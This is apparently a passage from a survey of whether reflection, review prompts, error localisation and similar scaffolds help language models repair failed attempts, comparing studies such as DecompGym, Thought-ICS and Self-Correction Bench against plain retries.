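Telling a model that it has failed seems to add little or nothing. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, gave Qwen3.6-27B four attempts at each of 167 hard theorems in Lean. It solved 45 when told only to produce a correct, complete proof, and 33 when the prompt also mentioned a failed earlier attempt. A specialised prover was almost unaffected, solving 34 of 137 without the notice and 35 with it. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, found no significant effect on real Python bugs.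 A failure notice took one model from 28% to 31% and a larger one from 48% to 41%. So the benefit of "try again" appears to come almost entirely from the program prompting the model again, rather than from the words.

Reflection can still beat plain retries when both get the same verdicts. In *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), agents had up to six attempts at web-page tasks, and the environment stopped them when they succeeded. Reflexion beat retries without memory in four of six combinations of model and test. Its largest gain was on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it raised GPT-5.4 nano from 39% to 55%, but it lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX from 50% to 46% on the same test.

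Bai and colleagues also varied how often an agent saw its own notes in the household game AlfWorld. It solved 76.1% of the tasks when it always saw them and 74.6% when it never did, but 81.3% when the program hid them a quarter of the time. Comparing the "always" and "never" settings, the agent solved 15 tasks only with the notes and 13 only without them. A written explanation of a failure can evidently make an agent persist with a wrong approach as well as help it correct one.

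Their own scaffold, VEX², is designed to limit this risk by having a language model divide the remaining attempts among several possible strategies. It beat plain retries in all six combinations, by 1.6 to 17 points, though the two gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance. The methods had equal numbers of attempts, but VEX² made an extra model call after each failure, so the comparison doesn't hold compute equal.

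Reflection gives current models a similar advantage on the first retry. *DecompGym* (2026) tests twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on writing programs that solve optimisation problems by a prescribed method. Of 119 failed first attempts, one retry with reflection fixed 94 and one fresh attempt fixed 67. By the tenth attempt, reflection had fixed 117 and fresh attempts had fixed 110.

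The reflecting models also received their old program and the judge's reasons for rejecting it. Their next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases when the judge had named a fault in the method, but in 25 of 64 when the feedback was only that the result missed its target. This suggests that the judge's reasons contributed more than the act of reflecting. Much of the early advantage also arose because one model repeatedly broke a single rule. If those rejections are counted as passes, the advantage falls from 27 problems to eight.

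A scaffold can also beat plain retries by adding knowledge of the task. In Aphale and Singh (2026), *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm. After each failure, a lookup table added a short instruction, such as a reminder to grasp an object before lifting it. With these instructions, the model recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures within five retries, compared with 68.3% for plain retries. The advantage remained when both methods had the same number of tokens.

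However, the instructions didn't have to match the failure. Instructions chosen for other failures worked in 86.1% of cases, and so did one fixed instruction per task. The gain therefore seems to come from human-written advice about the task, much like a template that explains a date format. In an earlier version of the test, reflections written by the model did worse than plain retries. The prepared advice could also be wrong. On a task that needed a different grip, it reduced recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

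### Can a model check its own plans?

Something outside the model decided when to stop in all of these loops except GPT-4's self-critique and the second runs in *DENSE*. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) let the model decide in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* and got large gains in planning, where Stechly and colleagues had mostly found losses.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a plan, checked it, and revised it up to ten times, stopping once it accepted a plan. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, this raised its score from 49.8% to 85.5%, or to 89.3% when a majority of five checks decided each verdict. The same loop reached 91.5% with correct verdicts from an outside validator, so self-checking with majority voting achieved about 95% of the validator's gain. On problems with three to seven blocks, self-checking achieved a smaller share of that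 gain, raising the score from 57.2% to 79.5%, compared with 92.7% with the validator.

The wording of the check accounted for most of the difference. The full prompt gave the domain's rules and asked the model to find each action's preconditions (what must be true before the action can happen), check that they held, and write down the resulting state. Bohnet and colleagues removed these parts in stages and tested the prompts on 1,000 problems. About 56% of the first plans were correct.

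| Critique prompt | Correct after ten revisions (%) |
|---|---|
| Rules and three-step check | 79.5 |
| Three-step check without the rules | 74.4 |
| "Verify each action" only | 64.0 |
| General request to verify the plan step by step | 57.5 |

A general request to check the plan barely helped, while the structured check added about 24 points with the same model and loop. This is strong evidence that structure can replace much of an external signal when a task has explicit rules.

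Step-by-step checking didn't have the same effect on GPT-4 when Stechly and colleagues tested it on Blocksworld. GPT-4 still rejected 24% of correct plans, and the self-critique loop solved 53% of problems instead of 55%. The experiments differ in several ways, including the model, the notation and the 16 worked examples that Gemini saw before planning. Capability probably matters too, since the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld. But on the Game of 24, GPT-4 showed the same pattern as Gemini. Step-by-step checking raised its accuracy as a judge from 87% to 99% and the loop's score from 3% to 32%, slightly more than the 28% from 15 plain tries with a perfect verifier.

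Bohnet and colleagues didn't compare self-critique with generating fresh plans using the same number of model calls, about 6 to 14 per problem. Extra samples probably don't explain the gain from self-critique. Without a check, a later plan is no more likely to be right than the first, and voting added only two points with GPT-4 on Blocksworld.

The practical value of self-critique is less clear, because formal planning problems already have validators that check plans correctly with little compute. Self-critique would be more useful for tasks like planning a holiday, where no validator exists, but there the model also lacks a complete list of rules to check against.

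Two other papers give reasons not to generalise from Blocksworld. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that the most expensive strategies cost 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success across four models. The most common failure was an action whose preconditions didn't hold, and the paper recommends using outside validators to block such actions. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves that in some kinds of planning domain, transformers can learn to check plans longer than those they were trained on, but that in others they shouldn't be expected to.

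### How to read a retry comparison

Most of the disagreement among these papers comes from differences in what information each method had, who decided when to stop, and how many attempts each method got.

| Study | Plain retry had | Scaffold also had | Who stopped the loop | Maximum attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stechly and colleagues, self-critique | Original prompt | Earlier answers and GPT-4's criticism | Verifier for retries, GPT-4 for self-critique | 15, or 25 for some retries |
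| Potamitis and Arora | Original prompt | Reflections or ratings of partial solutions | Checker or answer key | Set by budget |
| Renze and Guven | Notice of failure | Reflections written with the answer in view | Answer key | 2 |
| Verma | Original prompt | Failed program, with or without test output | Tests | 9 |
| Bai and colleagues | Original prompt | Notes on earlier failures | Environment | 6 |
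| *DecompGym* | Original prompt | Old program, judge's reasons and advice | Automatic checks and a judge | 10 |
| Bohnet and colleagues | Not tested | Earlier plans and the model's criticism | The model | 11 |

In the first and last rows, the model decided for itself when to stop the scaffold. Only these scaffolds could show that structure replaces an external signal, because the others already had one. When a checker stops only the plain retries, as in the first row, the comparison mostly measures the checker's effect.

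The maximum number of attempts can be misleading. A loop may not use the attempts it is allowed, as in Mirzaei's tests, where the Reflexion loop never ran. The advantage can also depend on the maximum chosen. In *DecompGym*, reflection was ahead by 27 problems after one retry and by seven after nine.

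## How much does structure contribute by itself?

In *DecompGym*, the models that reflected on a failure also saw their old program and the judge's reasons, so the results can't separate the benefit of the revision procedure from the benefit of that information. Ning, Li and Yu (2026) separated the two in *Revision or Re-Solving?* by asking a model to review an empty draft.

They studied pipelines in which one model writes an answer and a second model reviews it, and tested each question under four conditions:

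1. First model alone (x₁): it answers the question directly.
2. Review of a real draft (x₂): the second model gets the question and the first model's answer, looks for errors and writes an improved answer.
3. Fresh solution (x₃): the second model gets only the question, with the same direct prompt that the first model had.
4. Review of an empty draft (x₄): the second model gets the review prompt, but with a placeholder instead of the first model's answer.

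If each x stands for the accuracy in that condition, the gain from adding a reviewer is

x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄).

The first bracket is the re-solving effect, the gain from having a different model answer the question from scratch. The second is what Ning and colleagues call the scaffold effect, the gain from the review prompt and the form of a draft when there is no solution to review. The third is the content effect, the gain from the first model's work. The equation always holds because x₃ and x₄ cancel out.

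One of their tests was LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,054 competitive programming problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 533 of them alone. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini solved 644 when it saw only the question, 917 when it reviewed an empty draft, and 884 when it reviewed Flash-Lite's programs. The gain from 533 to 884 was 351 problems, or 33.3 percentage points. Re-solving added 111 problems (10.5 points), the scaffold added 273 (25.9 points), and the content of Flash-Lite's drafts subtracted 33 (3.1 points).

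For code, the empty draft was a stub, a short, valid Python function that does nothing. For multiple-choice questions, it was two vague sentences and an answer letter that a program picked effectively at random. Ning and colleagues avoided using a real answer to another question because it might have contained something useful.

### Multiple choice and code

The table gives the effects in percentage points for two pairs of models. In each pair, the model that did worse on these tests wrote the draft.

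| Test | Draft → review | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Flash-Lite → GPT-5 mini | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 | +17.7 |
| GPQA | GPT-4o mini → Gemini 3 Flash | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 | +54.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Flash-Lite → GPT-5 mini | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4o mini → Gemini 3 Flash | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 | +26.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Flash-Lite → GPT-5 mini | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 | +33.3 |
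| LiveCodeBench | GPT-4o mini → Gemini 3 Flash | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 | +49.6 |

On the two multiple-choice tests, re-solving accounts for most or all of the gain, and none of the scaffold or content effects is significant. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.9% on GPQA by itself and 87.4% when it reviewed GPT-4o mini's answers, so the first model added cost without improving accuracy. GPT-5 mini did slightly better with a draft than without one on both tests, by six questions out of 198 and 12 out of 451.

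The multiple-choice placeholder is less neutral than the code stub because it contains a random letter. On a four-option question, that letter is wrong about three times in four, and a reviewer that trusts it will lose marks. The scaffold effect could therefore be zero because a small loss from the letter cancels out a small benefit from the review prompt, though there is no sign in the data of either effect being large.

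On LiveCodeBench, the scaffold effect is by far the largest in both pairs. Both content effects are negative and significant, meaning that a reviewer did better when given an empty function than when given another model's attempt.

Ning and colleagues then swapped the models' roles. Compared with an empty draft, drafts from the stronger model raised Flash-Lite's GPQA score by 14.6 points and GPT-4o mini's by 26.8. On LiveCodeBench, the gains were 3.2 and 25.1 points. The random letter probably inflates the GPQA gains a little, since the gains over a direct answer were smaller, at 9.6 and 23.3 points. But GPT-4o mini's revisions lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash's GPQA drafts from 89.9% to 57.6%.

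### Anchoring on a weak draft

Ning and colleagues attribute the harm from weak code drafts to anchoring, which Verma also found in models that saw their own failed programs. A draft program already fixes how to read the input, which functions to define and how to organise the work. A reviewer that edits it is likely to keep many of those decisions, including bad ones, even if it would have written sound code from scratch. A reviewer can easily discard a multiple-choice answer, which is only a letter and two short reasons.

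They illustrate this with one example and don't measure how much of each draft survived the review. But they report how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred across the four conditions, which allows a further check. If anchoring explains the loss, the loss should come from problems where the draft was wrong. The table compares results on the same problems with an empty draft and with a real one.

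| Reviewer | First model's draft | Problems | Solved with empty draft | Solved with real draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Right | 533 | 514 | 516 |
| GPT-5 mini | Wrong | 521 | 403 | 368 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Right | 300 | 298 | 296 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Wrong | 754 | 608 | 527 |

Nearly all the harm comes from wrong drafts. GPT-5 mini solved 35 fewer problems when given them, and Gemini 3 Flash solved 81 fewer. Right drafts made almost no difference, because the reviewers could already solve nearly all the problems that came with them. On GPQA, wrong drafts had no consistent effect. GPT-5 mini got six more questions right with them than with the placeholder, and Gemini 3 Flash got six fewer.

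For GPT-5 mini, the content effect grew from −0.6 points on easy problems to −3.4 on medium and −5.1 on hard ones, partly because Flash-Lite got more of the hard problems wrong. If correct drafts had no effect at any level, wrong drafts lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the problems they affected by about 2 points at the easy level, 6 at the medium level and 8 at the hard level, so each wrong draft also did more damage on harder problems.

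These counts fit the anchoring account, but they would look the same if the reviewer had missed the bug and returned the program mostly unchanged. Either way, the practical remedy is to withhold drafts that are probably wrong, which is hard for a pipeline without an external signal to identify them.

### Is the coding gain really a gain from structure?

A gain of 26 or 43 points from a function that does nothing is suspiciously large. The direct prompt may have been poor, in which case the empty draft would only have corrected for its flaws, as Huang and colleagues did by rewriting the first prompt in Self-Refine's word-list task.

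Other testers' scores for the same models support this. Vals AI, an independent testing company, reports results without a review step on its *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard. The table lists them beside Ning and colleagues' scores, in percent.

| Model | Direct prompt | Reviewing an empty stub | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1 | 87.0 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.1 | 86.0 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52.2 | 61.4 | 80.1 |
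| GPT-4o mini | 28.2 | 26.5 | 26.4 |

For GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the stub raised the score to almost exactly what Vals AI gets without a stub. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, reports 90.8% for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, on its *LiveCodeBench Benchmark* page. The direct scores were again low when Ning and colleagues reran the same direct prompt for the role-reversed experiment, with the two models scoring 59.5% and 43.7%.

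The comparison isn't exact. Vals AI uses hidden tests, while Ning and colleagues used the public ones, but this should have made the direct scores higher, not lower. Reasoning settings are a more serious problem, because Ning and colleagues left every model on its provider's defaults. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports GPQA scores of 86.9% for Flash-Lite and 82.3% for GPT-5 mini, both at high reasoning settings. In Ning and colleagues' test, Flash-Lite scored only 61.6%. It evidently ran well below its best on everything, and at high settings it would have been the stronger of the two models on GPQA.

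The settings don't explain GPT-5 mini's results as easily. Its direct GPQA score of 76.3% is six points below the figure in the model card. Something went wrong with code in particular, where its direct score of 61.1% is about 19 points below the card's 80.4%, though the card's figure covers only the more recent LiveCodeBench problems.

The pattern of failures would also be odd if the models simply lacked ability. GPT-5 mini missed a quarter of the easy problems with the direct prompt, although Vals AI describes existing models as near-perfect on them. It failed 214 problems that Flash-Lite had solved with the same prompt, then solved 202 of them when it reviewed an empty stub. Gemini 3 Flash failed 104 problems that GPT-4o mini had solved, then solved 103 of them with the stub.

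In the role-reversed experiment, GPT-4o mini revised Gemini 3 Flash's programs and raised the share that passed from 43.7% to 51.6%, although it could solve only 28.2% of the problems by itself. Some of Gemini's programs probably contained a sound method in a form that failed the tests, and a weaker model could fix the form. This is more likely than GPT-4o mini having found many better algorithms than Gemini 3 Flash.

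### What the neutral stub rules out

The original stub was specific to the problem in one respect: it used the function name the problem required, or outlined a main program if the solution had to read typed input. A solution with the wrong function name can fail every test, so the stub might have helped just by supplying the right one.

Ning and colleagues tested this by replacing the original stub with a neutral one, a fixed function called "solution" that only raises an error. GPT-5 mini scored 86.4% with the neutral stub and 87.0% with the original. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.1% and 86.0%. Neither difference is significant, so the gain doesn't depend on the function name. It doesn't seem to depend on the outline for reading input either, since the neutral stub had none.

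That leaves the general idea of filling in a piece of code, and the review prompt. The direct prompt asks for a solution with no explanation. The review prompt tells the model to check a program carefully for errors and suboptimal logic, then return a better one, which could easily lead the model to reason for longer. Ning and colleagues report no token counts, so the scaffold effect may include the effect of extra computation.

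The results by difficulty hint that formatting doesn't fully explain the gap between the direct prompt and the stub. GPT-5 mini scored 21% lower with the direct prompt than with the stub on easy problems, 25% lower on medium ones and 45% lower on hard ones. Random formatting faults would lower the score by about the same percentage at every level. The larger drop on hard problems could come from too little reasoning, but it could also come from formatting faults that happened to be more common on those problems.

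Testing the review prompt without a draft and testing a better direct prompt would largely settle the matter. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) already has a better direct prompt. Its official prompt ends with a Python block for the model to complete, containing either starter code or the comment "YOUR CODE HERE". Ning and colleagues left this stub out of their direct prompt.

If a better direct prompt had given Gemini 3 Flash the 85.6% that Vals AI reports, and everything else were unchanged, the second LiveCodeBench row would be +57.1 for re-solving, +0.4 for the scaffold and −7.9 for content, much like the GPQA rows. The harm from weak drafts would remain, because Ning and colleagues measured it with the same review prompt on both sides, but the benefit of structure would almost disappear. Their 42.9 points are better read as showing how far a bare prompt can fall short than how much structure helps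 someone who already prompts the model well. GPT-4o mini, whose direct score was already normal, gained nothing from the stub.

### Random labels

Another control keeps the structure but scrambles it. In *Reasoning Scaffolding*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to reason in labelled steps. Each of the seven labels, such as "Contrast and Concession" and "Conclusion and Summary", specifies what kind of step the model should write next.

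The labels came from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. A program split each solution into steps and labelled them by keyword, so a step beginning with "but" was labelled a contrast. GPT-4.1 then corrected the labels. The small model trained jointly on predicting the next label and writing the next step to fit a given label. This training changes the model's weights, so it is a much larger intervention than a prompt.

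Wen and colleagues varied only the source of the labels at test time. On StrategyQA, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 75.5% before training. It scored 85.8% with correct labels, 84.3% with labels from a trained predictor, and 77.6% with random labels.

The 2.1-point gain with random labels may not come only from working in steps, whatever the steps are, because the model was also trained on thousands of worked solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning on such solutions, without labels, gave 76.0% or 76.8%, depending on their length. That leaves about one point for the random labels, or six of the 687 test questions. The same holds on the other four tests, where the score with random labels falls between the two fine-tuning scores. On MATH-500, the untrained model scored 76.4%, random labels gave 89.4%, and ordinary fine-tuning gave 88.2% and 90.1%.

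Wen and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that even a nonsensical scaffold is useful because it divides the reasoning into steps. The results fit better with the tiny gain that Claude got from Jeong and colleagues' housing-law templates.

Random labels may also do some harm, which would hide a small benefit from working in steps. One example question is whether a victim of domestic violence in the United States can drop the charges. The random sequence places a conclusion label at the third step, before the model has examined the law. The model picks the wrong option and generates 18 more steps supporting it. With the labels in the proper order, the model first examines who brings a criminal case, and reaches the right answer.

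On StrategyQA, reasoning with the steps in the right order scored about eight points higher than with the steps in random order, and extra text is unlikely to explain the gain. Reasoning with the labels took about 1,500 tokens per question, seven times as many as the untrained model used, but the model fine-tuned on long solutions used nearly 1,900 and scored only 76.8%.

The correct labels may contain more than structure, though. If Wen and colleagues derived them for the test questions as they did for training, each sequence came from DeepSeek-R1's solution to that same question. The labels would then show where a stronger model had doubts and when it was ready to conclude, which is outside information about the problem. The predicted labels are the fairer test, because the predictor sees only the question and the steps so far. They kept 8.8 of the 10.3 points, but the predictor had also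 learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the small model was using knowledge of how to reason that it hadn't produced itself.

### Cognitive tools

*Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti, 2025) shows large gains without training. Its scaffold offers the model four "tools", each a separate call to the same model with its own prompt. One breaks down the question, one recalls similar solved problems, one examines the current answer, and one finds the first bad step and proposes a new route from there. The model decides which tools to call and when, and the results go back into its main line of reasoning.

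GPT-4.1's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, close to the 44.6% of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the model went from eight correct answers to 13. The results for open models are more dependable because they are averages over more than eight runs. Llama 3.3-70B went from 13.1% to 29.8% on the AIME and from 57.0% to 74.7% on MATH-500. Smaller models gained less. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, went from 12.5% to 14.6% on the AIME.

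Ebouky and colleagues didn't match the computation used by the baseline and the scaffold. The baseline is a single call with the words "Solve the math problem" in front of the question, while the scaffold can make several calls with long prompts. They report no token counts and no majority vote over repeated samples, so extra computation could account for some or most of the gain.

The scaffold also lets the model write Python code, runs the code and returns the output. In the worked example, Llama 3.1-8B has to find the greatest common divisor of 3339, 2961 and 1491. Without the scaffold, it makes a subtraction error and answers 3. With the scaffold, it first calls the tool that breaks down the question, then writes a short program that prints the correct answer, 21. The tool that examines answers then approves it. The prompts guided the model towards a calculation, but the Python interpreter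 did the arithmetic, so at least part of this success came from outside the model.

Ebouky and colleagues also tested one other structured method, a single prompt that takes the model through eight fixed steps, from restating the problem to verifying the solution. They compared it with the tools on 50 mathematics questions and got these scores, in percent:

| Model | Plain prompt | Eight-step prompt | Cognitive tools |
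|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.6 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 48.9 | 47.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 52.8 | 66.0 | 80.0 |

The eight-step prompt lowered two scores slightly and raised two. The tools scored 6 to 14 points higher than the prompt. Ebouky and colleagues credit this to modularity, meaning that each operation runs in its own uncluttered context and the model chooses the order. But the tools also had more calls and the Python interpreter, which the eight-step prompt lacked.

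They also tried each tool separately on the same kind of questions. Each of the four raised Llama 3.3-70B's score from 52.8% to between 74.9% and 79.5%. Such similar gains are surprising, because restating a question and looking for the first error are very different operations. A simpler explanation is that most of the gain came from something all four versions shared, such as the general instructions, the chance to make another call or, if it was available in these runs too, the interpreter. An empty tool that returns a fixed, meaningless sentence would test this, just as the empty draft tests a review.

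## Does structure help a model find its own mistakes?

One of Ebouky and colleagues' cognitive tools prompts the model to find the first bad step in its work and try another approach from there. To do this, the model must detect that the answer is wrong, locate the step where the reasoning failed, and repair it. An answer key can only do the first of these. It can show that 27 apples is wrong, but not where the arithmetic went wrong. A scaffold might help the model locate the error, for instance by dividing the reasoning into numbered steps.

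### Locating as the weak link

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can locate mistakes and whether they can repair them. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one chain, the model drops "hypochlorite" at the fourth step while sorting four words alphabetically. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. When the researchers supplied the true location and had PaLM 2 continue from there, accuracy rose on all five tasks.

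Asking GPT-4 to reason about each step before judging it didn't reliably help it find mistakes. Its score rose from 65% to 91% on tracking shuffled objects but fell from 68% to 10% on logical deduction. Tyen and colleagues suspect that each extra call gives the model another chance to flag a mistake that isn't there.

Later work found the same weakness. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate the first error even with a correct solution to compare against. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B did badly at locating its own errors in a guessing conversation. The paper suggests that one reason is that the misunderstanding that caused an error may still be there when the model tries to diagnose it.

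Locating an error doesn't guarantee a right answer. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), adding a correction at a located error raised final accuracy by only 3.79 points on average. On very hard questions, the models often got stuck again later in the solution. When only one repair was allowed per solution, repairing the earliest error worked best.

### Thought-ICS

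Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, argue that models can locate their own errors if the reasoning has clear steps. Their scaffold, Thought-ICS, works as follows:

1. Generate. The program has the model write one step at a time, each a single observation, calculation or deduction, until it reaches an answer.
2. Verify. An oracle or the model itself judges the answer. If the verdict is "right", the loop ends.
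3. Locate. The program numbers the steps, and the model names the first wrong one. In the version without an oracle, the model can also report that it found no error, which ends the loop.
4. Backtrack. If the model names step e, the program keeps steps 1 to e − 1 and deletes the rest.
5. Resample. The model continues from the last step kept, and the loop returns to verification, for up to ten corrections.

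In one example, Qwen-32B has to find the distance between two parallel lines. After the oracle rejects its answer, the model identifies step 4 as the mistake, but the faulty method began at step 3, so the new continuation gives another wrong answer. The model then identifies step 3, uses a different method and gets the right answer, 7.

The researchers tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on 540 questions from three competition mathematics sets and three multiple-choice tests. The abstract reports a 20–40% gain in accuracy with an oracle, but the conclusion reports 15–31%, which matches the full results if read as percentage points.

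Samanta and colleagues call the steps kept after backtracking a "clean prefix" if they contain no error. They had no human labels, so they used three Claude models to judge where the first error was. Depending on the model, 36–90% of attempts to locate an error left a clean prefix, compared with 17–67% in a version of the loop without numbered steps. Repairs were 2.7 times as likely to succeed from a clean prefix as from one that still contained an error. Some of that difference may arise because problems whose errors are easier to locate are also easier to solve.

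This test is more lenient than the one GPT-4 did poorly on in 2023. A prefix counts as clean if the model names the first error or any earlier step, so a model that always named step 1 would score 100%. The larger models didn't do this, and often named the same step as the Claude models. The model also had the oracle's signal that there was an error to find, whereas some of Tyen and colleagues' chains contained none.

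### Pointing to a step or quoting it

Token-ICS, the version without numbered steps, started from the same first answers, joined into continuous text. To locate an error, the model had to quote the faulty passage word for word, and the program searched for the quotation. The program found no match in 26.9% of attempts, and those attempts were wasted. With numbered steps, only 0.8% of attempts failed.

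The table pools the six tests for each model, with an oracle judging the answers in both loops.

| Model | First answers right (%) | With quotations (%) | With numbered steps (%) | Extra questions solved with numbers | Unusable quotations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 48.0 | 54.4 | 64.6 | 55 | 58 |
| LLaMA-3B | 27.8 | 44.8 | 56.9 | 65 | 46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.3 | 74.8 | 79.8 | 27 | 31 |
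| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.8 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 18 | 21 |
| LLaMA-8B | 32.4 | 56.5 | 63.0 | 35 | 19 |
| Qwen-14B | 56.7 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 10 | 18 |
| Qwen-32B | 60.9 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 5 | 11 |
| LLaMA-70B | 62.2 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 8 | 5 |

The advantage of numbered steps is largest for models that quoted badly and almost disappears for models that quoted well. Overall, 65.5% of attempts with numbers left a clean prefix, compared with 47.5% of attempts with quotations. These figures appear to count unusable quotations as failures. If so, the rates among usable attempts are about 66% with numbers and 65% with quotations.

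So most of the benefit seems to come from giving the model an easier way to point to a step. A smaller benefit remains for models with at least 14 billion parameters. On responses where both methods gave a usable location, these models chose a step after the first error 25% of the time when they identified steps by number and 30% when they quoted them. The difference is real, but modest compared with the paper's claim that structure makes it possible for models to locate their own errors.

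### The missing comparison with fresh attempts

Samanta and colleagues didn't test whether the loop beats starting from scratch with the same oracle. Their only sampling baseline was a majority vote over ten answers, without an oracle. The corrections used about 8,700 tokens per problem on average, and a first answer used about 1,300, so the same number of tokens would have been enough for six or seven fresh attempts. A fresh attempt also always starts from a clean prefix, because it keeps nothing from the previous one.

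On multiple-choice questions, random guessing would have corrected more wrong answers than Thought-ICS did. With four options and an oracle that stops the loop at the right answer, ten random guesses would correct 94% of wrong answers, even with repeats. On GPQA, Thought-ICS corrected between 41% and 59% of each model's wrong answers. The gains on the three multiple-choice tests are therefore weak evidence that the models found their mistakes.

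The mathematics results are more informative, and they vary a lot by model. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, GPT-OSS-120B scored 91% with the loop and 73% with a majority vote. Qwen-32B scored 72% with either method, although only the loop had an oracle. Qwen-7B scored 62% with the loop and 64% with the vote.

### When the model has to judge its own answers

Without an oracle, the model also has to detect its own errors. Here the basic loop corrected 10.8% of wrong first answers and made 3.9% of right ones wrong. By the break-even rule, revision at those rates raises accuracy only if fewer than about 73% of the first answers are right.

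The models got worse at recognising right answers as the rounds went on. At the first check, they accepted 89% of right answers and flagged 55% of wrong ones. Over all rounds, they accepted 74.9% of right answers and flagged 75.7% of wrong ones. Part of this decline is probably a selection effect. Answers that the model accepts leave the loop, so the later rounds contain mostly questions on which it tends to reject its own answers, whether they are right or wrong. Even so, a model that reaches a right answer in a late round has a good chance of discarding it.

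An improved version, Thought-ICS-F, checks answers with separate verification questions and uses the resulting criticism to locate and repair errors. Scores for six of the eight models changed by −0.4 to +3.9 points. The two GPT-OSS models gained 15.9 and 22.2 points, but they gained almost as much from Self-Refine, which doesn't locate errors in individual steps.

The GPT-OSS gains probably came more from extra computation than from finding errors. On the AIME, GPT-OSS-120B went from 28% to 83% without an oracle, well above the 59% it reached with an oracle in the basic loop. The researchers had made it write its solutions without its usual hidden reasoning, and its first answers averaged only about 530 tokens. The checks then used about 10,000 tokens per problem, enough to solve many of the problems again in full.

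For Qwen-32B, the Thought-ICS-F loop and voting can be roughly compared at similar token use. The first answer and the loop together used about 5,100 tokens per problem, and a vote over ten answers would use about 5,500 if each were as long as a first answer. The loop reached 65.9% and the vote 66.5%.

### Is the ability already there?

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by placing the same wrong solution either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues.

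The measure, called the blind spot, is

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the proportion by which its accuracy falls when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. If it reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% when it is in its own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. It also raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy with thinking mode off from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with thinking on.

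The word "Wait" carries no information about the problem, so its effect is good evidence that a cue can trigger an ability the model already has. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several widely used sets of example conversations, the typical reply contains no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so a scaffold that adds "Wait" has less room to help them.

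Two features of the test limit what it implies for scaffolds. First, every solution contained an error, so "Wait" was always needed. In practice, deciding when to add it requires a verdict on whether the solution is wrong, just as a retry prompt does. Second, the errors were planted rather than made by the models. When Tsui put errors that models had made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them.

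Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors without adding any cue. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model altered a detail such as an operator or a decimal point, and the first model then finished the solution. In one case, the altered text multiplied overtime pay by 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued the calculation, then corrected the multiplier to the 1.2 given in the problem.

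These are some of the results on GSM8K, in percent:

| Model | Undisturbed | After an error in its own opening | After an error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| QwQ-32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

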